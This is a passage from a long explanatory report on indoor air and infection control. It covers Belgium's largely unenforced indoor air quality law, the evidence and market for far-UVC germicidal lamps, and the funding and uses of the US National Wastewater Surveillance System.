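No operator has to reach either level. FPS Public Health (2023), the federal health ministry, told businesses that the levels were meant to guide those who wanted to invest in better air. Vandenbroucke had told the committee that new buildings were a small part of the stock in many sectors and that strict deadlines for old ones were impossible in practice. The law relies on disclosure instead. Operators would learn how good their air was, customers would see the label, and competition or embarrassment might push operators to improve the air.

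### Which duties took effect

The Belgian government's 2022 announcement, *Adoption de la loi sur la qualité de l'air intérieur* (news.belgium.be), gave firm dates for the duties to begin, but four years later none of the duties is binding.

| Duty | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meter, risk analysis and action plan | 10 December 2023 | Voluntary since 1 October 2024; mandatory for the first places from 1 January 2027 and for all by the end of 2037 |
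| Certificate and label | 1 January 2025 | Voluntary once a procedure exists; mandatory in 2038 at the earliest |
| Reaching level A or B | None | Voluntary |

FPS Public Health's *FAQ* states that "there are currently no obligations". In 2026, *Update on the indoor air quality legislation*, from the Belgian occupational health service Mensura, still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date. The ministry has not formally dropped any duty, but the label has been delayed by at least 13 years. Without it, customers have no official way to compare the air in different cafés.

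The delay is odd because the law let the government postpone the duties only until 1 January 2026. The explanation appears to be a separate clause that lets the government decide which places the duties cover, so it can meet the final date and still exempt every place for now. Timmerman, a health ministry official, notes in the presentation *From Law to Public Health Impact* (2026) that a royal decree, not the law itself, set the phased timetable.

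Timmerman also reports that the ministry had not yet published the certification decree, which would settle who may certify a building, how often inspections take place, what the label contains and who pays. Forty inspectors and controllers from the ministry's service for animals, plants and foodstuffs will enforce the law across the whole country. Breaches carry fines of €100 to €1,000 before the surcharge that Belgium adds to criminal fines, and obstructing an inspector can lead to up to six months in prison.

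Rules on equipment came into force much sooner. Since 22 March 2024, carbon dioxide meters newly put on the Belgian market have had to meet accuracy criteria because, according to FPS Public Health, two meters side by side did not always show the same value. A February 2024 decree requires companies to get approval before selling an air purifier as protection against airborne viruses. It permits fine-particle filters, electrostatic devices that collect particles, and ultraviolet light of 240 to 280 nanometers. It bans ozone, cold plasma and ultraviolet outside that range, including far-UVC lamps (200 to 235 nanometers), unless the maker obtains an exemption by proving that the device is safe and effective.

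These rules were easier to bring in because they apply to manufacturers and importers, a small group. Nobody has to retrofit a building, and existing meters could stay in use.

### What owners and legislators objected to

Cost was the main objection, and it predated the law. During the pandemic Pedro Facon, Belgium's COVID-19 commissioner, wanted a carbon dioxide meter in every classroom, but told The Irish Times (*Belgium imposes ventilation rules for businesses to combat new Covid surge*) that schools in particular were protesting about the expense. In the committee debate on the bill, Sofie Merckx of the far-left PVDA-PTB warned that it could be the last straw for small cafés, cinemas and theaters. Large venues more often have ventilation systems already and can spread the cost of new ones over more customers. Merckx asked for free expert advice, subsidies and cheap loans instead of fines,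 and said that the hospitality sector had apparently reacted badly.

Objections also came from the governing parties. Daniel Bacquelaine of the liberal MR and Nawal Farih of the Christian democratic cd&v supported better ventilation but pointed out that many businesses were struggling to survive the energy crisis. Several members also asked whether owners who invested in ventilation could stay open in the next pandemic. Such a guarantee would have given owners a private return on spending that mostly benefits other people.

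A meter and a risk analysis cost far less than a new ventilation system, which the law never required anyone to buy. That addresses the objection about cost, but the government weakened its case for the remaining paperwork by removing the most expensive requirement. Kathleen Depoorter of the Flemish nationalist N-VA asked whether it was the right time to make businesses spend heavily if missing the reference levels had no real consequences. Dominiek Sneppe of the far-right Vlaams Belang did not see why a law with optional levels needed sanctions.

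Energy use is a serious objection to outdoor air, though less so to filters. If the example classroom drew its extra 325 cubic feet a minute from outdoors on a day when it is 40°F outside and 70°F inside, warming that air would take about 3 kilowatts, while two portable cleaners would use perhaps 120 watts. Vandenbroucke answered that modern ventilation systems recover most of the heat from the air they expel, and that insulation should not come at the expense of the air people breathe. That works for a new system, but a café owner with an old building and a high gas bill would have had to open a window. Standard 241 avoids much of the problem by counting filtered air toward its requirements and applying only in periods of high risk.

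Liability could deter owners in both countries. Bodenschatz calls 241 a "standard of care", which in law means the conduct expected of a reasonably careful professional. An owner may worry that a tenant who falls ill will cite the standard in court even though no code requires it. Following the standard could also protect an owner, and without court cases nobody can say which effect is stronger. Belgium's law has a clearer problem. Once certification starts, inspectors will be able to penalize an operator whose ventilation falls below its certified condition, but not one whose air was poor from the beginning. This gives a cautious operator a reason to seek certification before making improvements.

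Owners can also fairly say that the benefit is unproven. No trial has tested whether buildings that follow 241 have fewer infections, and trials of air cleaners in schools and care homes gave mixed results. *Ventilatie en Binnenluchtkwaliteit* (Bolle, 2023), a Belgian presentation on the law, responds with estimates of the harm. It cites the British figure of £23 billion a year for infections and a French study that put the annual cost of indoor pollutants at €19 billion, or 0.8% of national income. These estimates describe the size of the problem but not the share that a meter on a restaurant wall would prevent, which is probably small unless somebody acts on the reading.

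In September 2022, before the law passed, Laurence Hennuy of the green group Ecolo-Groen told the committee that people already saw the risk of catching COVID-19 as very low and might think the investment out of proportion to it. In 2026, Timmerman lists public acceptance among the difficulties, because indoor air pollution is often less visible than other environmental risks. Vandenbroucke had hoped to address this by collecting the certification results in a national database, which would show how good the air in Belgium's buildings was and where it was improving. The ministry cannot fill the database until it has a certification procedure.

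## Far-UVC lamps: promising evidence, few installations

Filters and open windows clean a room by moving air, so noise and heating bills limit how much clean air an owner will supply. Far-UVC lamps instead inactivate microbes in the air with ultraviolet light at a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, and they can do this silently from the ceiling of an occupied room. In theory, a few lamps could clean a classroom's air several times faster than the CDC's target requires. Companies were already selling the lamps in 2022, but few buildings have them, and no published randomized trial has compared infections with and without them.

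### Why 222 nanometers

Conventional germicidal lamps pass a current through mercury vapor and emit ultraviolet light at about 254 nanometers, which damages the genetic material that microbes need to reproduce. This light can also injure people, so engineers enclose the lamps, as in Munich's classroom units, or mount them above head height.

Far-UVC lamps contain krypton chloride gas instead. Proteins strongly absorb their shorter-wavelength light, so it penetrates living tissue much less. According to Scientific American's *These UV Devices Could Keep Indoor Air Free of Viruses* (2022), it does not get past the layer of dead cells on the skin or the film of tears on the eye. Bacteria and viruses are much thinner than either layer, so the light still reaches their genetic material.

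This safety margin holds only if the lamp emits the right wavelength. Krypton chloride also emits a little longer-wave ultraviolet, which penetrates further, so better lamps filter it out. David Brenner, a Columbia University physicist whose laboratory did much of the early work on far-UVC, told the magazine that a home device emitting the wrong wavelengths could do damage.

### From light to air changes

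Light and ventilation both remove a constant share of the remaining live virus from one moment to the next, so engineers can express the effect of a lamp in air changes:

eACH = susceptibility × average light intensity × 3,600.

Susceptibility is how readily the light inactivates a particular pathogen, in square centimeters per millijoule (cm²/mJ). Intensity is in milliwatts per square centimeter (mW/cm²), averaged over the whole room. A milliwatt is one millijoule per second, so multiplying by 3,600 turns a rate per second into a rate per hour. Brenner's laboratory measured a susceptibility of about 4.1 for one of the coronaviruses that cause common colds. At an intensity of 0.001 mW/cm², or one microwatt,

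eACH = 4.1 × 0.001 × 3,600 ≈ 15.

The example classroom already has 5 eACH. Another 15 would cut the steady concentration of live virus by three-quarters.

Susceptibility is the least certain number in the formula. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, the registry entry for a Canadian trial, cites preliminary data that light at the legal exposure limit inactivates 90% of airborne human coronaviruses in 8 minutes. If this refers to the older limit of 23 mJ/cm² over eight hours, susceptibility would be about 6, giving 22 eACH in the same room. The data probably also come from Brenner's laboratory, in which case they are not an independent check.

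Other measurements are much higher. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of airborne bacteria that found 35 to 184 eACH at intensities of 0.1 to 2.7 microwatts. Under the formula, these results imply susceptibilities of roughly 20 to 100. The paper also cites a study in an occupied space that found 1,480 eACH at 0.82 microwatts, which implies about 500. Microbes differ in susceptibility, but a spread this wide probably also reflects how each team measured the light, mixed the air and collected its samples. In the bacterial study, 27 times as much light produced only about five times as many air changes, although the formula predicts a proportional increase. Planning with a susceptibility of 4.1 is cautious compared with these results, but real rooms have furniture that casts shadows and corners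 where the air barely moves.

### Skin, eyes and ozone

Exposure limits determine how bright the lamps can be. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional body whose workplace limits are influential but not law, used to allow 23 mJ/cm² of 222-nanometer light over an eight-hour day. Brenner (2025), in *Far-UVC Light*, told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the limit was raised in 2022 to 160 mJ/cm² for the eyes and 480 for the skin. Eight hours in light of one microwatt per square centimeter gives a dose of about 29 mJ/cm², which is above the old limit but less than a fifth of the new eye limit. With a susceptibility of 4.1, a room lit evenly to the old limit would get about 12 eACH, and one lit to the new eye limit about 80. Not every country has adopted the change. A trial that Kristensen and colleagues ran in Denmark in 2024 and 2025 still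 had to comply with the limit of 23 mJ/cm².

The evidence on skin is fairly reassuring. Brenner's group exposed hairless mice to as much as 400 mJ/cm² a day, five days a week for 66 weeks, and detected no skin cancer. Experiments on skin left over from surgery found no difference in response by age, sex or skin color. There is less evidence on eyes, although the brow shades them from overhead light. In tests with a manikin, at the position where the eyes received the highest dose, their average dose was 5.8% of the maximum skin dose. Small studies in a simulated office in Scotland and a medical examination room in Japan found no harm to the eyes. But a lamp in a school would shine on the same teachers for decades, and the technology is too new for anyone to have followed people that long.

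Ozone is the more practical concern. Light at 222 nanometers splits some oxygen molecules in air, and the fragments form ozone, a gas that irritates the lungs. The ozone can also react with vapors from cleaning products and furniture to make ultrafine particles. Brenner concludes that these effects are significant only when lamps exceed current exposure limits in very airtight rooms. Gavriel Kleinwaks, who works on indoor air at the nonprofit 1Day Sooner, thinks far-UVC should be used only in well-ventilated rooms, and that concern about these byproducts is probably the main reason the technology lacks researchers' full support. Poorly ventilated rooms have the most to gain from the lamps, but they are also where ozone builds up.

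In the Danish researchers' first readings, ozone levels were too low for their instrument to detect. They still expanded the monitoring because most earlier measurements came from small, empty rooms, and they plan to publish the results separately.

### Chambers, occupied rooms and hospital surfaces

Laboratory experiments leave little doubt that far-UVC inactivates airborne microbes. In 2018, Brenner's group found that a low-power lamp inactivated more than 95% of the influenza virus floating past it. The group and British researchers then tested far-UVC on airborne *Staphylococcus aureus* in a room-size chamber at the University of Leeds and measured well over 100 eACH. The team expected this bacterium to resist ultraviolet better than coronaviruses do.

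Brenner's slides also report a test in a room where staff were cleaning mouse cages. The air contained a lot of mouse norovirus, which does not infect people, and the lamps reduced live virus by more than 99%. This is better evidence than a chamber test, because people were moving around and the virus came from animals rather than a laboratory sprayer.

Evidence from hospitals is weaker. Anderson, Lott and colleagues found only 14 studies in health facilities up to September 2025 (*The impact of far-UVC on pathogen reduction in healthcare facility built environments*). Twelve sampled only once, after exposures of five seconds to 18 hours. Thirteen tested surfaces and only four tested air, although disinfecting air would be far-UVC's most important use in a respiratory pandemic. In six studies, a sensor switched the lamp off whenever someone entered its light, which gives up far-UVC's main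 advantage over conventional ultraviolet. Ten of the 14 disclosed a conflict of interest, and manufacturers funded four.

Every study that sampled surfaces fully lit by the lamps found fewer microbes. The largest effect in air was a ten-million-fold reduction in a test virus after 45 minutes in a bathroom. The two studies of rooms in normal use are more informative, but their results conflict. One alternated a week of far-UVC with a week of ordinary cleaning in a bathroom for 74 days and found no significant difference in air or surface samples. The other found 55% to 77% fewer bacteria on surfaces while the lamps were on. A separate comparison found that HEPA filters cleaned air better than far-UVC, though none of the differences were statistically significant.

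The laboratory figures may overstate how well far-UVC works on exhaled virus, because researchers usually make their test particles by spraying a liquid that contains virus. Exhaled particles also contain mucus, proteins and salts, which could shield a virus from light. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that develops defenses against airborne disease, set up its EXHALE grants to test this. In October 2025 it awarded about $1 million to two teams, according to *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient*, from the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC). UNMC will test far-UVC on particles containing influenza and the COVID-19 virus, while Emory University and Virginia Tech will study influenza. Blueprint expected the first results in mid-2026, but neither team appears to have published any by December.

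### Trials in care homes

Care homes are a good place to test whether germicidal ultraviolet affects infection rates. Residents are frail and rarely go out, so researchers can clean the air in most of the places where they meet other people. Three trials have tested it in care homes since 2021, two of them with far-UVC. A rate ratio below 1 means fewer infections with the lamps.

| Trial | Light | Comparison | Infection rate ratio (95% CI) |
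|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 2021–2023 | Conventional ultraviolet in common areas | Randomized, 8 zones in 4 homes | 0.91 (0.77–1.09) |
| Denmark, 2024–2025 | Far-UVC in common rooms | Not randomized, 1 home against 10 | 0.12 (0.04–0.34) |
| Denmark, 2024–2025 | Far-UVC in common rooms and bedrooms | Not randomized, 1 home against 10 | 0.69 (0.23–2.07) |
| Nova Scotia, from 2021 | Far-UVC in common areas | Randomized with placebo lamps, 550 residents in 3 homes | Not published |

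The South Australian trial is the strongest published test of germicidal ultraviolet in care homes, although it did not use far-UVC. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, divided each of four homes into two zones and installed 179 appliances in total. They ran the appliances in one zone for six weeks and left them off in the other, then swapped the zones after a two-week break. After seven rounds, they had counted 248 respiratory infections with the appliances off and 227 with them on, a difference that chance could easily explain.

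In a second analysis, based on the trend in infections over the whole study, there were 12.2% fewer infections a week with the appliances on, a statistically significant difference. The planned analysis deserves more weight because the team added the second one after the pandemic had forced it to extend the trial. Staff also knew when the appliances were running, and a resident could count as a case on symptoms alone, so expectations may have affected who was counted.

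This trial was too small to settle whether ultraviolet light brings a modest benefit, because the researchers sized it to detect a halving of infections. Detecting a 15% reduction would take more than ten times as many residents, since the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect. The appliances also covered only corridors, lobbies and dining rooms, but staff wash and feed many residents in their own rooms.

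The large benefit in the Danish result for common rooms is probably wrong. It rests on a single home, where 76 residents had 12 infections that needed hospital treatment, compared with 600 among 470 residents in the ten homes without lamps. The home with lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms had far more ultraviolet light but much less apparent benefit, which is the opposite of what a real effect should produce. Other differences could explain the first home's low rate. Its residents were younger, and staff cleaned its common rooms every day, compared with once a week in the other home with lamps. The outcome also included urinary infections, many of which come from bacteria that residents already carry and that lamps could not stop.

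Kristensen and colleagues acknowledge most of this and call for a randomized trial. UV Medico, which made the lamps, did some of the work, and the team registered their own trial only in April 2026, a year after it ended. During checks, the researchers found that somebody had unplugged a few lamps, which is relevant to all passive defenses.

The Nova Scotia trial should provide much better evidence. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, the protocol by Nix, Meeker and colleagues (2024), describes a randomized trial of far-UVC in long-term care. The researchers assigned groups of 18 to 36 residents who live together to either far-UVC lamps or placebo lights in dining rooms and corridors, where residents spend three to four hours a day. Neither residents nor staff were supposed to know which lights they had, an advantage over the other two trials.

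The trial has taken much longer than planned. In 2022, Scientific American reported that it had begun in October 2021 with 200 residents and that results were expected in early 2023. Hospital News reports that Research Nova Scotia, a provincial funding body, put $1.7 million into the trial in 2021. The funder later added $1.1 million, partly because better lamps had become available (Research Nova Scotia, 2023). The registry now lists the trial as completed, but no results appear to have been published. Kleinwaks writes that the entire field is waiting for them. Even a clear result would come from only three homes, and a null result would not show whether the lamps failed or the residents caught their infections elsewhere.

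France's public agency for research on AIDS and emerging infections is funding another trial, a randomized crossover study of germicidal ultraviolet in nursing homes. Cornille, Luneau and colleagues describe it in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*.

### Upper-room ultraviolet, an earlier success that faded

In the late 1930s and 1940s, the biologist William Wells and his colleagues put conventional ultraviolet lamps high on the walls of schools in suburban Philadelphia. Warm air rises from people and equipment, passes through the light and sinks back into the lower part of the room with fewer live microbes. Measles spread much less in those schools, and many other schools and hospitals installed the lamps.

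The method still compares well with ventilation. US guidance recommends six air changes an hour for hospital examination rooms, which many ventilation systems struggle to supply. According to William Bahnfleth, the engineer cited in the previous section, upper-room ultraviolet can easily deliver the equivalent of two or three times as many while using much less energy. But it needs a fairly high ceiling, which ruled it out for many of the Bradford classrooms.

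Use of the lamps fell once vaccines and other stronger measures became available, though many tuberculosis wards still have them. For measles this was a sensible choice, because a vaccinated child is protected at home and on the bus as well as in class. But schools also gave up a defense that works against pathogens that have no vaccine. The consequences became apparent only in 2020, when it was too late to reinstall lamps in most schools.

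COVID-19 revived some interest in upper-room lamps. Harvard Medical School lists hospitals, airports, schools, gyms, homeless shelters and churches among the US sites that installed them during the pandemic, but doesn't say how many. In October 2026, CHAIR, a Canadian coalition for preventing infections in hospitals and the community, announced pilots of a fan-assisted version throughout hospital facilities in Winnipeg and British Columbia (*Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention*, 2026). So far the project has letters of intent from the health authorities but has not reached installation.

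### Few lamps and short-lived makers

The number of far-UVC lamps in use is unclear, but the known installations are small. The two Danish care homes had about 126 between them. Edward Nardell, a Harvard physician who studies airborne infection, had some fitted in the Boston piano bar where he sings, and estimates that they provide 35 eACH. A commenter on Kleinwaks's essay says his dance organization uses four, and another mentions a couple in a San Francisco venue. In 2022, Scientific American reported installations on buses. No large school system, landlord or government appears to have adopted the lamps across its buildings.

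The price of far-UVC lamps has fallen. Nardell estimated in 2022 that a lamp cost about $2,000 with installation and would last around 15 months if it ran continuously. That is about 11,000 hours, or more than seven years of use for eight hours a day, 180 school days a year. By December 2025, a plug-in model called Aerolamp sold for $500. It uses a design from the nonprofit OSLUV. Kleinwaks works with OSLUV's researchers and trusts them, but 1Day Sooner has no equipment to test the lamp independently.

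At that price, far-UVC could compete with filters for very high rates of air cleaning. The Danish team used five lamps in common rooms of 78 square meters, slightly smaller than the example classroom, and reached an average of 1.27 microwatts, or as much as 19 eACH by the formula. If the cheaper lamp were equally powerful, five would cost $2,500. Nine portable cleaners would supply nearly as much clean air and cost $2,700, plus $720 a year for filters. But the filters' performance is well established, and they also remove dust and smoke.

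Far-UVC companies are small and financially fragile. Anderson and colleagues found lamps from seven manufacturers in their 14 studies, including Mynatek, Ushio and UV Medico. Kleinwaks describes the far-UVC companies that 1Day Sooner has dealt with as typically close to failure, and says some sold lamps that fell short of their stated power. Until recently, hardly any companies sold lamps off the shelf, so a buyer had to call the company, pay for a consultation and often wait for an installer.

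In the United States, which agency regulates a lamp depends largely on what its maker claims. The FDA regulates lamps sold for a medical purpose. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covers other devices sold to kill microbes, but does not review whether they work before they go on sale. Martonicz (2026), in *Whole-Room Microbial Reduction Devices*, reports that regulators and hospital leaders discussed this split at a conference, along with the risks of unauthorized claims. They advised hospital staff to check a device's regulatory status themselves instead of relying on the vendor. A school district has less expertise to do that than a hospital, and ASHRAE's engineering standards, according to Kleinwaks, give no guidance on using germicidal ultraviolet.

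### Why buyers hold back

Weak evidence and financially weak companies make each other worse. Businesses want a cost-benefit analysis, which nobody can do well without data on infections. Collecting that data is expensive and slow. People dislike feeling like part of an experiment, which makes ethical approval harder, and by the time a research team has approval and money, its lamp supplier may have closed. Poor sales discourage investors and leave the remaining companies with little money for research.

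Companies also have reason to fear a trial. A sales representative told Kleinwaks that he was worried about a large but loosely controlled study, because engineers who advise building managers read the literature and a null result would discourage them. US officials have told 1Day Sooner that they want more excitement from the private market before they fund research, but a government standard would probably reassure private buyers.

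Lack of proof cannot be the only reason so few far-UVC lamps have been installed. Ionizers, which give particles an electric charge, sell well as air purifiers even though some emit ozone and researchers who spoke to Kleinwaks consider them basically ineffective. Kleinwaks suggests that buyers see ionizers as all-purpose air cleaners, but far-UVC lamps affect only microbes. A cheap particle counter shows the particle level falling when a filter is running, but it can't detect a lamp inactivating viruses.

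The buyer also receives only a small part of the benefit. MRC-IDE, a modeling group at Imperial College London, simulated lamps in schools, workplaces and leisure venues but not in homes. With lamps in a random 10% of that floor area, and each lamp assumed to stop 80% of transmission where it was installed, annual infections fell by about 9% for an influenza-like virus and about 4% for a virus like the one that causes COVID-19. Most people who avoided an infection would have no connection with the buildings with lamps. Choosing the riskiest buildings raised the reductions to about 16% and 5.5%, but the owners of crowded, badly ventilated buildings may be the least able to pay.

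In the same model, an influenza-like epidemic never took off when lamps covered the riskiest 60% of floor area. When they covered a random 10%, a new COVID-like virus infected almost as many people as it did without lamps. The assumed 80% is much larger than any effect a care-home trial has reliably found, so these results are better evidence about the value of coverage than about how well the lamps work.

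Matysik, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *Cost–benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission*, estimated the lamps' return to society. They modeled restaurants, offices and waiting rooms in Switzerland and Germany, accounting for room size, the number of people and existing ventilation. They converted avoided infections into healthcare savings, economic gains and years of healthy life, then divided the total by the cost of buying, installing, running and maintaining the lamps.

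| Scenario | Benefit per unit of cost, Switzerland | Benefit per unit of cost, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Normal winter, 22 weeks | 30–290 | 10–110 |
| COVID-like pandemic, 4-week wave | 65–430 | 30–190 |
| Severe pandemic, 8-week wave | 2,300–20,500 | 1,000–9,000 |

If these ratios were right, a German restaurant at the bottom of the range for a normal winter would break even if it received only a tenth of the benefit. Few owners buy lamps, which suggests that they either receive even less or do not believe the numbers. There is some reason to doubt the numbers, since the reduction in infections comes from a model of airborne spread, and Matysik and colleagues say that the lamps still need validation in real settings.

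The South Australian trial gives a rough comparison. About 90 appliances ran at any one time over a total of 42 weeks, and the zones where they ran had 21 fewer infections, or about one for every four appliances. A $500 lamp with a benefit-cost ratio of 30 would have to produce $15,000 of benefit, if its whole cost were counted against one winter. At the trial's rate, each avoided infection would then have to be worth more than $60,000. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since the trial used a different kind of ultraviolet, a restaurant serves many more people than a care home corridor, and the calculation leaves out the people whom those residents would have infected. But the gap is big enough to treat the Swiss-German ratios as an upper estimate until a trial supports them.

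Kleinwaks says careful research might find that far-UVC is almost never worth buying for a single owner in normal times but is invaluable in a pandemic. Governments would then have a reason to stockpile lamps, pay for their installation, and switch them on only in an emergency. They would not need to persuade each owner, but someone would still have to maintain lamps that had never been used.

### Who pays for the missing evidence

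Philanthropy has paid for much of the recent work on far-UVC in the United States, but the largest philanthropic funder of biosecurity is now less interested in it. That funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has supported Blueprint Biosecurity, whose work includes far-UVC, protective equipment and disinfectant vapors. In its 2026 biosecurity *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving said it expected to direct more than $100 million to the field that year, but it placed far-UVC outside its core priorities, among subjects it was "much less likely to fund".

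The call does not explain that choice. Its stated aim for clean air and protective equipment is to reduce the pathogens people inhale by "orders of magnitude", using tools that can be deployed at scale. In the example classroom, 15 eACH of far-UVC would reduce inhaled virus by a factor of four. A good respirator can reduce it much more, and governments can store respirators for years without installing anything, but respirators are an active defense.

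Blueprint has also invited research teams to propose studies for a larger program, Far-UVC for Infection Reduction, which is meant to measure infections in people. The program has not yet reported results. A trial large enough to detect a modest effect would cost far more than the $1 million Blueprint committed to EXHALE. Nova Scotia has already spent $2.8 million on three homes.

The US government is spending more, mainly on other technology. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) has a $150 million program on clean indoor air. SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026), a digest of a New York Times report by Carl Zimmer, describes a prototype air monitor from the program. The environmental engineer Linsey Marr built it for places such as day care centers. It collects airborne particles and identifies what is in them almost in real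 time, which used to take two days.

Such a monitor could show an owner how much virus is in a room and help them decide when to run the lamps, much as a particle counter does for filters. It would need to distinguish live virus from inactivated virus, because ultraviolet leaves the particles in the air. The demonstration Zimmer watched detected a dust-mite allergen, not a virus.

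## The US wastewater network: built on emergency funds, kept on short contracts

Marr's air monitor is still a prototype, but American laboratories have been tracking viruses in sewage nationwide for six years. The CDC launched the National Wastewater Surveillance System (NWSS) in September 2020 to join separate local efforts into one network, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026). The network then grew with the help of emergency money from the American Rescue Plan Act, which also paid for school filters. By March 2024, more than 1,400 sites could detect the coronavirus, but Axios' *Funding crunch threatens a key virus-fighting tool* (2024) was already warning that the money was unreliable.

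In June 2026 the network had about 1,300 sites serving 144 million people, or roughly two in five Americans, according to *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* in The Sick Times, a news site that covers Long COVID. It now tests for influenza, bird flu, RSV, measles and mpox as well as COVID-19. Coverage is uneven, with 80 sites in California and fewer than five each in Louisiana and Mississippi.

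The CDC has been spending about $125 million a year on the network, less than $1 for each person it covers. By comparison, bringing the example classroom up to ASHRAE 241 would cost about $11 a year per occupant. Sewage testing also has a record of officials acting on the results, which Munich's air cleaners and Belgium's meters lack.

### From sewer to activity level

Treatment plant staff usually collect a sample of untreated sewage over 24 hours, once or twice a week. A laboratory concentrates the virus, extracts its genetic material and uses PCR to count copies of a target sequence. Rain dilutes sewage, so the laboratory or the CDC adjusts the count for the plant's flow and the number of people it serves, or for the amount of a harmless pepper virus that people excrete at a fairly steady rate.

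Counts from different plants are still not comparable, because laboratories use different methods and viruses decay more in long, warm sewers. The CDC therefore compares each plant with its own past. It sets a baseline near the bottom of the plant's usual range, at the tenth percentile, and calculates

activity level = e^((ln C − ln B) ÷ s),

where C is the current concentration, B is the baseline and s is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the plant's readings. A plant at its baseline has a level of 1. Suppose the concentration of the COVID-19 virus rises to five times the baseline at a plant where s is 0.8. The level is then 7.5, which is "moderate" on the scale in CDC's *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026). At a plant with more erratic readings, where s is 1.2, the same rise gives 3.8, which is "low". "Very high" starts above 11.6.

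Each state or national figure is the median across its plants, so a small town's plant counts as much as a big city's. If 60% of a state's plants are "low" and 40% are "very high", the state is "low". In Louisiana and Mississippi, the median comes from at most four plants each.

The CDC's choice of baseline and categories affects how high virus levels appear to the public. Ladyzhets (2026), in *National COVID-19 trends, September 29*, notes that the CDC's baseline uses only the last two years of data, so recent levels of infection count as normal. That month the CDC rated the national level "low", while WastewaterSCAN, a separate network run by university researchers, rated it "high". The CDC had also changed its categories in August. The Pandemic Mitigation Collaborative, whose researchers are sharp critics of the agency, reports in its *COVID-19 Data Dashboard* (2026) that the new labels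 generally put the same amount of virus one category lower. A hospital planning its winter staffing may prefer a scale that compares this month with recent ones, but someone with a weak immune system who wants to know how much virus is around could easily misread it.

The CDC updates its national page every Friday with the previous week's data, so some readings are nearly two weeks old when they appear. Local officials can learn of a detection sooner. According to Oregon State University, Oregon's health authority tells the local health department about a measles detection before the CDC publishes it.

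### State grants and one company

The CDC leaves most of the testing to others. It gives grants to state health departments, which arrange sampling with local utilities and either test the samples themselves or work with a university. Massachusetts, for example, has been moving the work into its state laboratory, as the grants encouraged. Utilities take part voluntarily. Colorado began in 2020 with 68 utilities, according to an Associated Press story in the Sentinel Colorado, and now hosts one of six "centers for excellence" that help other states expand their testing.

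To fill gaps in the national map, the CDC pays a company to test wastewater where state programs are weak. Verily, a health technology firm, has held this contract since fall 2023, and other companies held earlier versions. The Sick Times counted more than 100 Verily sites, while the CDC counted about 200. All of these sites depend on the renewal of a single contract.

### What the network found and who acted

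An early test came in July 2022, when doctors in New York State diagnosed polio in a man it had paralyzed. Most people with polio have no symptoms, so researchers used sewage to trace its spread. David Larsen, a Syracuse University epidemiologist who works with the state on surveillance, told The Sick Times that "we wouldn't have known how far it had spread without wastewater". In September, after the virus had turned up in the sewage of another county, Governor Kathy Hochul declared an emergency that allowed pharmacists, midwives and ambulance crews to give polio vaccine.

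Measles provides better evidence of early warning. Colorado began testing sewage for it in May 2025, and in August a sample from Mesa County tested positive about a week before doctors confirmed two cases. Neither patient knew of any exposure. Officials traced 225 of their contacts and found five more cases. They had already used the wastewater result to add staff and to advise the public on symptoms and vaccination, according to a letter to Congress published by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026). Contact tracing would have followed the two diagnoses anyway, so the gain was about a week of preparation. That week matters because measles can infect up to 90% of exposed people without immunity, according to CDC's *National Wastewater Surveillance of Wild-type Measles Virus to Support Measles Outbreak Response*.

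New Mexico officials were concentrating on a large measles outbreak in the southeast when wastewater testing detected the virus in Sandoval County, 300 miles away. In response, the health department alerted doctors and the public there and lowered its threshold for testing patients.

The longest warning was found too late to use, when Oregon researchers tested preserved sewage from the area of a 30-case measles outbreak and detected the virus in samples from about 10 weeks before the first reported case. Health officials had needed 15 weeks to stop the outbreak, which was in a close-knit community that does not readily seek medical care. Oregon now tests routinely, and CDC's *Optimizing Measles Wastewater Detections for Public Health Response* describes a comparison of four thresholds for deciding when a detection should prompt action. Choosing a threshold is hard because sewage testing can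 be extremely sensitive. Researchers in Cook County, Illinois, traced one signal to a single patient. A low threshold could send staff after a traveler who has already left, while a high one could lose the early warning.

These measles results also show the value of an existing network, because laboratories could add a new test to samples that plants were already collecting. The CDC expanded measles testing to 630 sites in 48 states in 2025. It also added bird flu testing, which 152 sites now carry out.

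Sewage testing was even faster at detecting BA.3.2, a variant of the COVID-19 virus that appeared in the United States in late 2025. Marc Johnson, a virologist at the University of Missouri, said that by the time anyone found it in an American patient, wastewater researchers had already found it in about 20 states. Johnson and others mapped its spread using sewage and samples from arriving travelers. But no official appears to have changed a decision because of the finding, and officials could do less about a new variant of a virus that was already everywhere.

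### What early warning could be worth

The most cited estimate of the network's value comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organization. *The Value of Environmental Surveillance for Pandemic Response* (Lima, Lim and colleagues, 2024) modeled the first year of a new pandemic like COVID-19, with and without a system that tests the environment for the pathogen, and estimated the system's net benefit at $1,620 per person. A later version lowered this to $1,450, with a range of $609 to $2,740. It assumes that the system gives warning five days before syndromic surveillance, which tracks patients' symptoms, and estimates that this would reduce first-year deaths from 149 to 134 per 100,000 people.

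Avoided deaths could account for almost all of the monetary benefit. US agencies commonly value a life saved at $10 million or more. At $10 million, 15 fewer deaths per 100,000 people are worth $1,500 per person. Few of these gains would appear in government accounts, so they are harder to weigh against a budget request.

Still, testing would pay for itself even if it delivered only a fortieth of the estimated benefit, assuming a 1% annual chance of such a pandemic. At that rate, the expected benefit is $14.50 per person per year, while a program costing $120 million a year costs each American about 35 cents.

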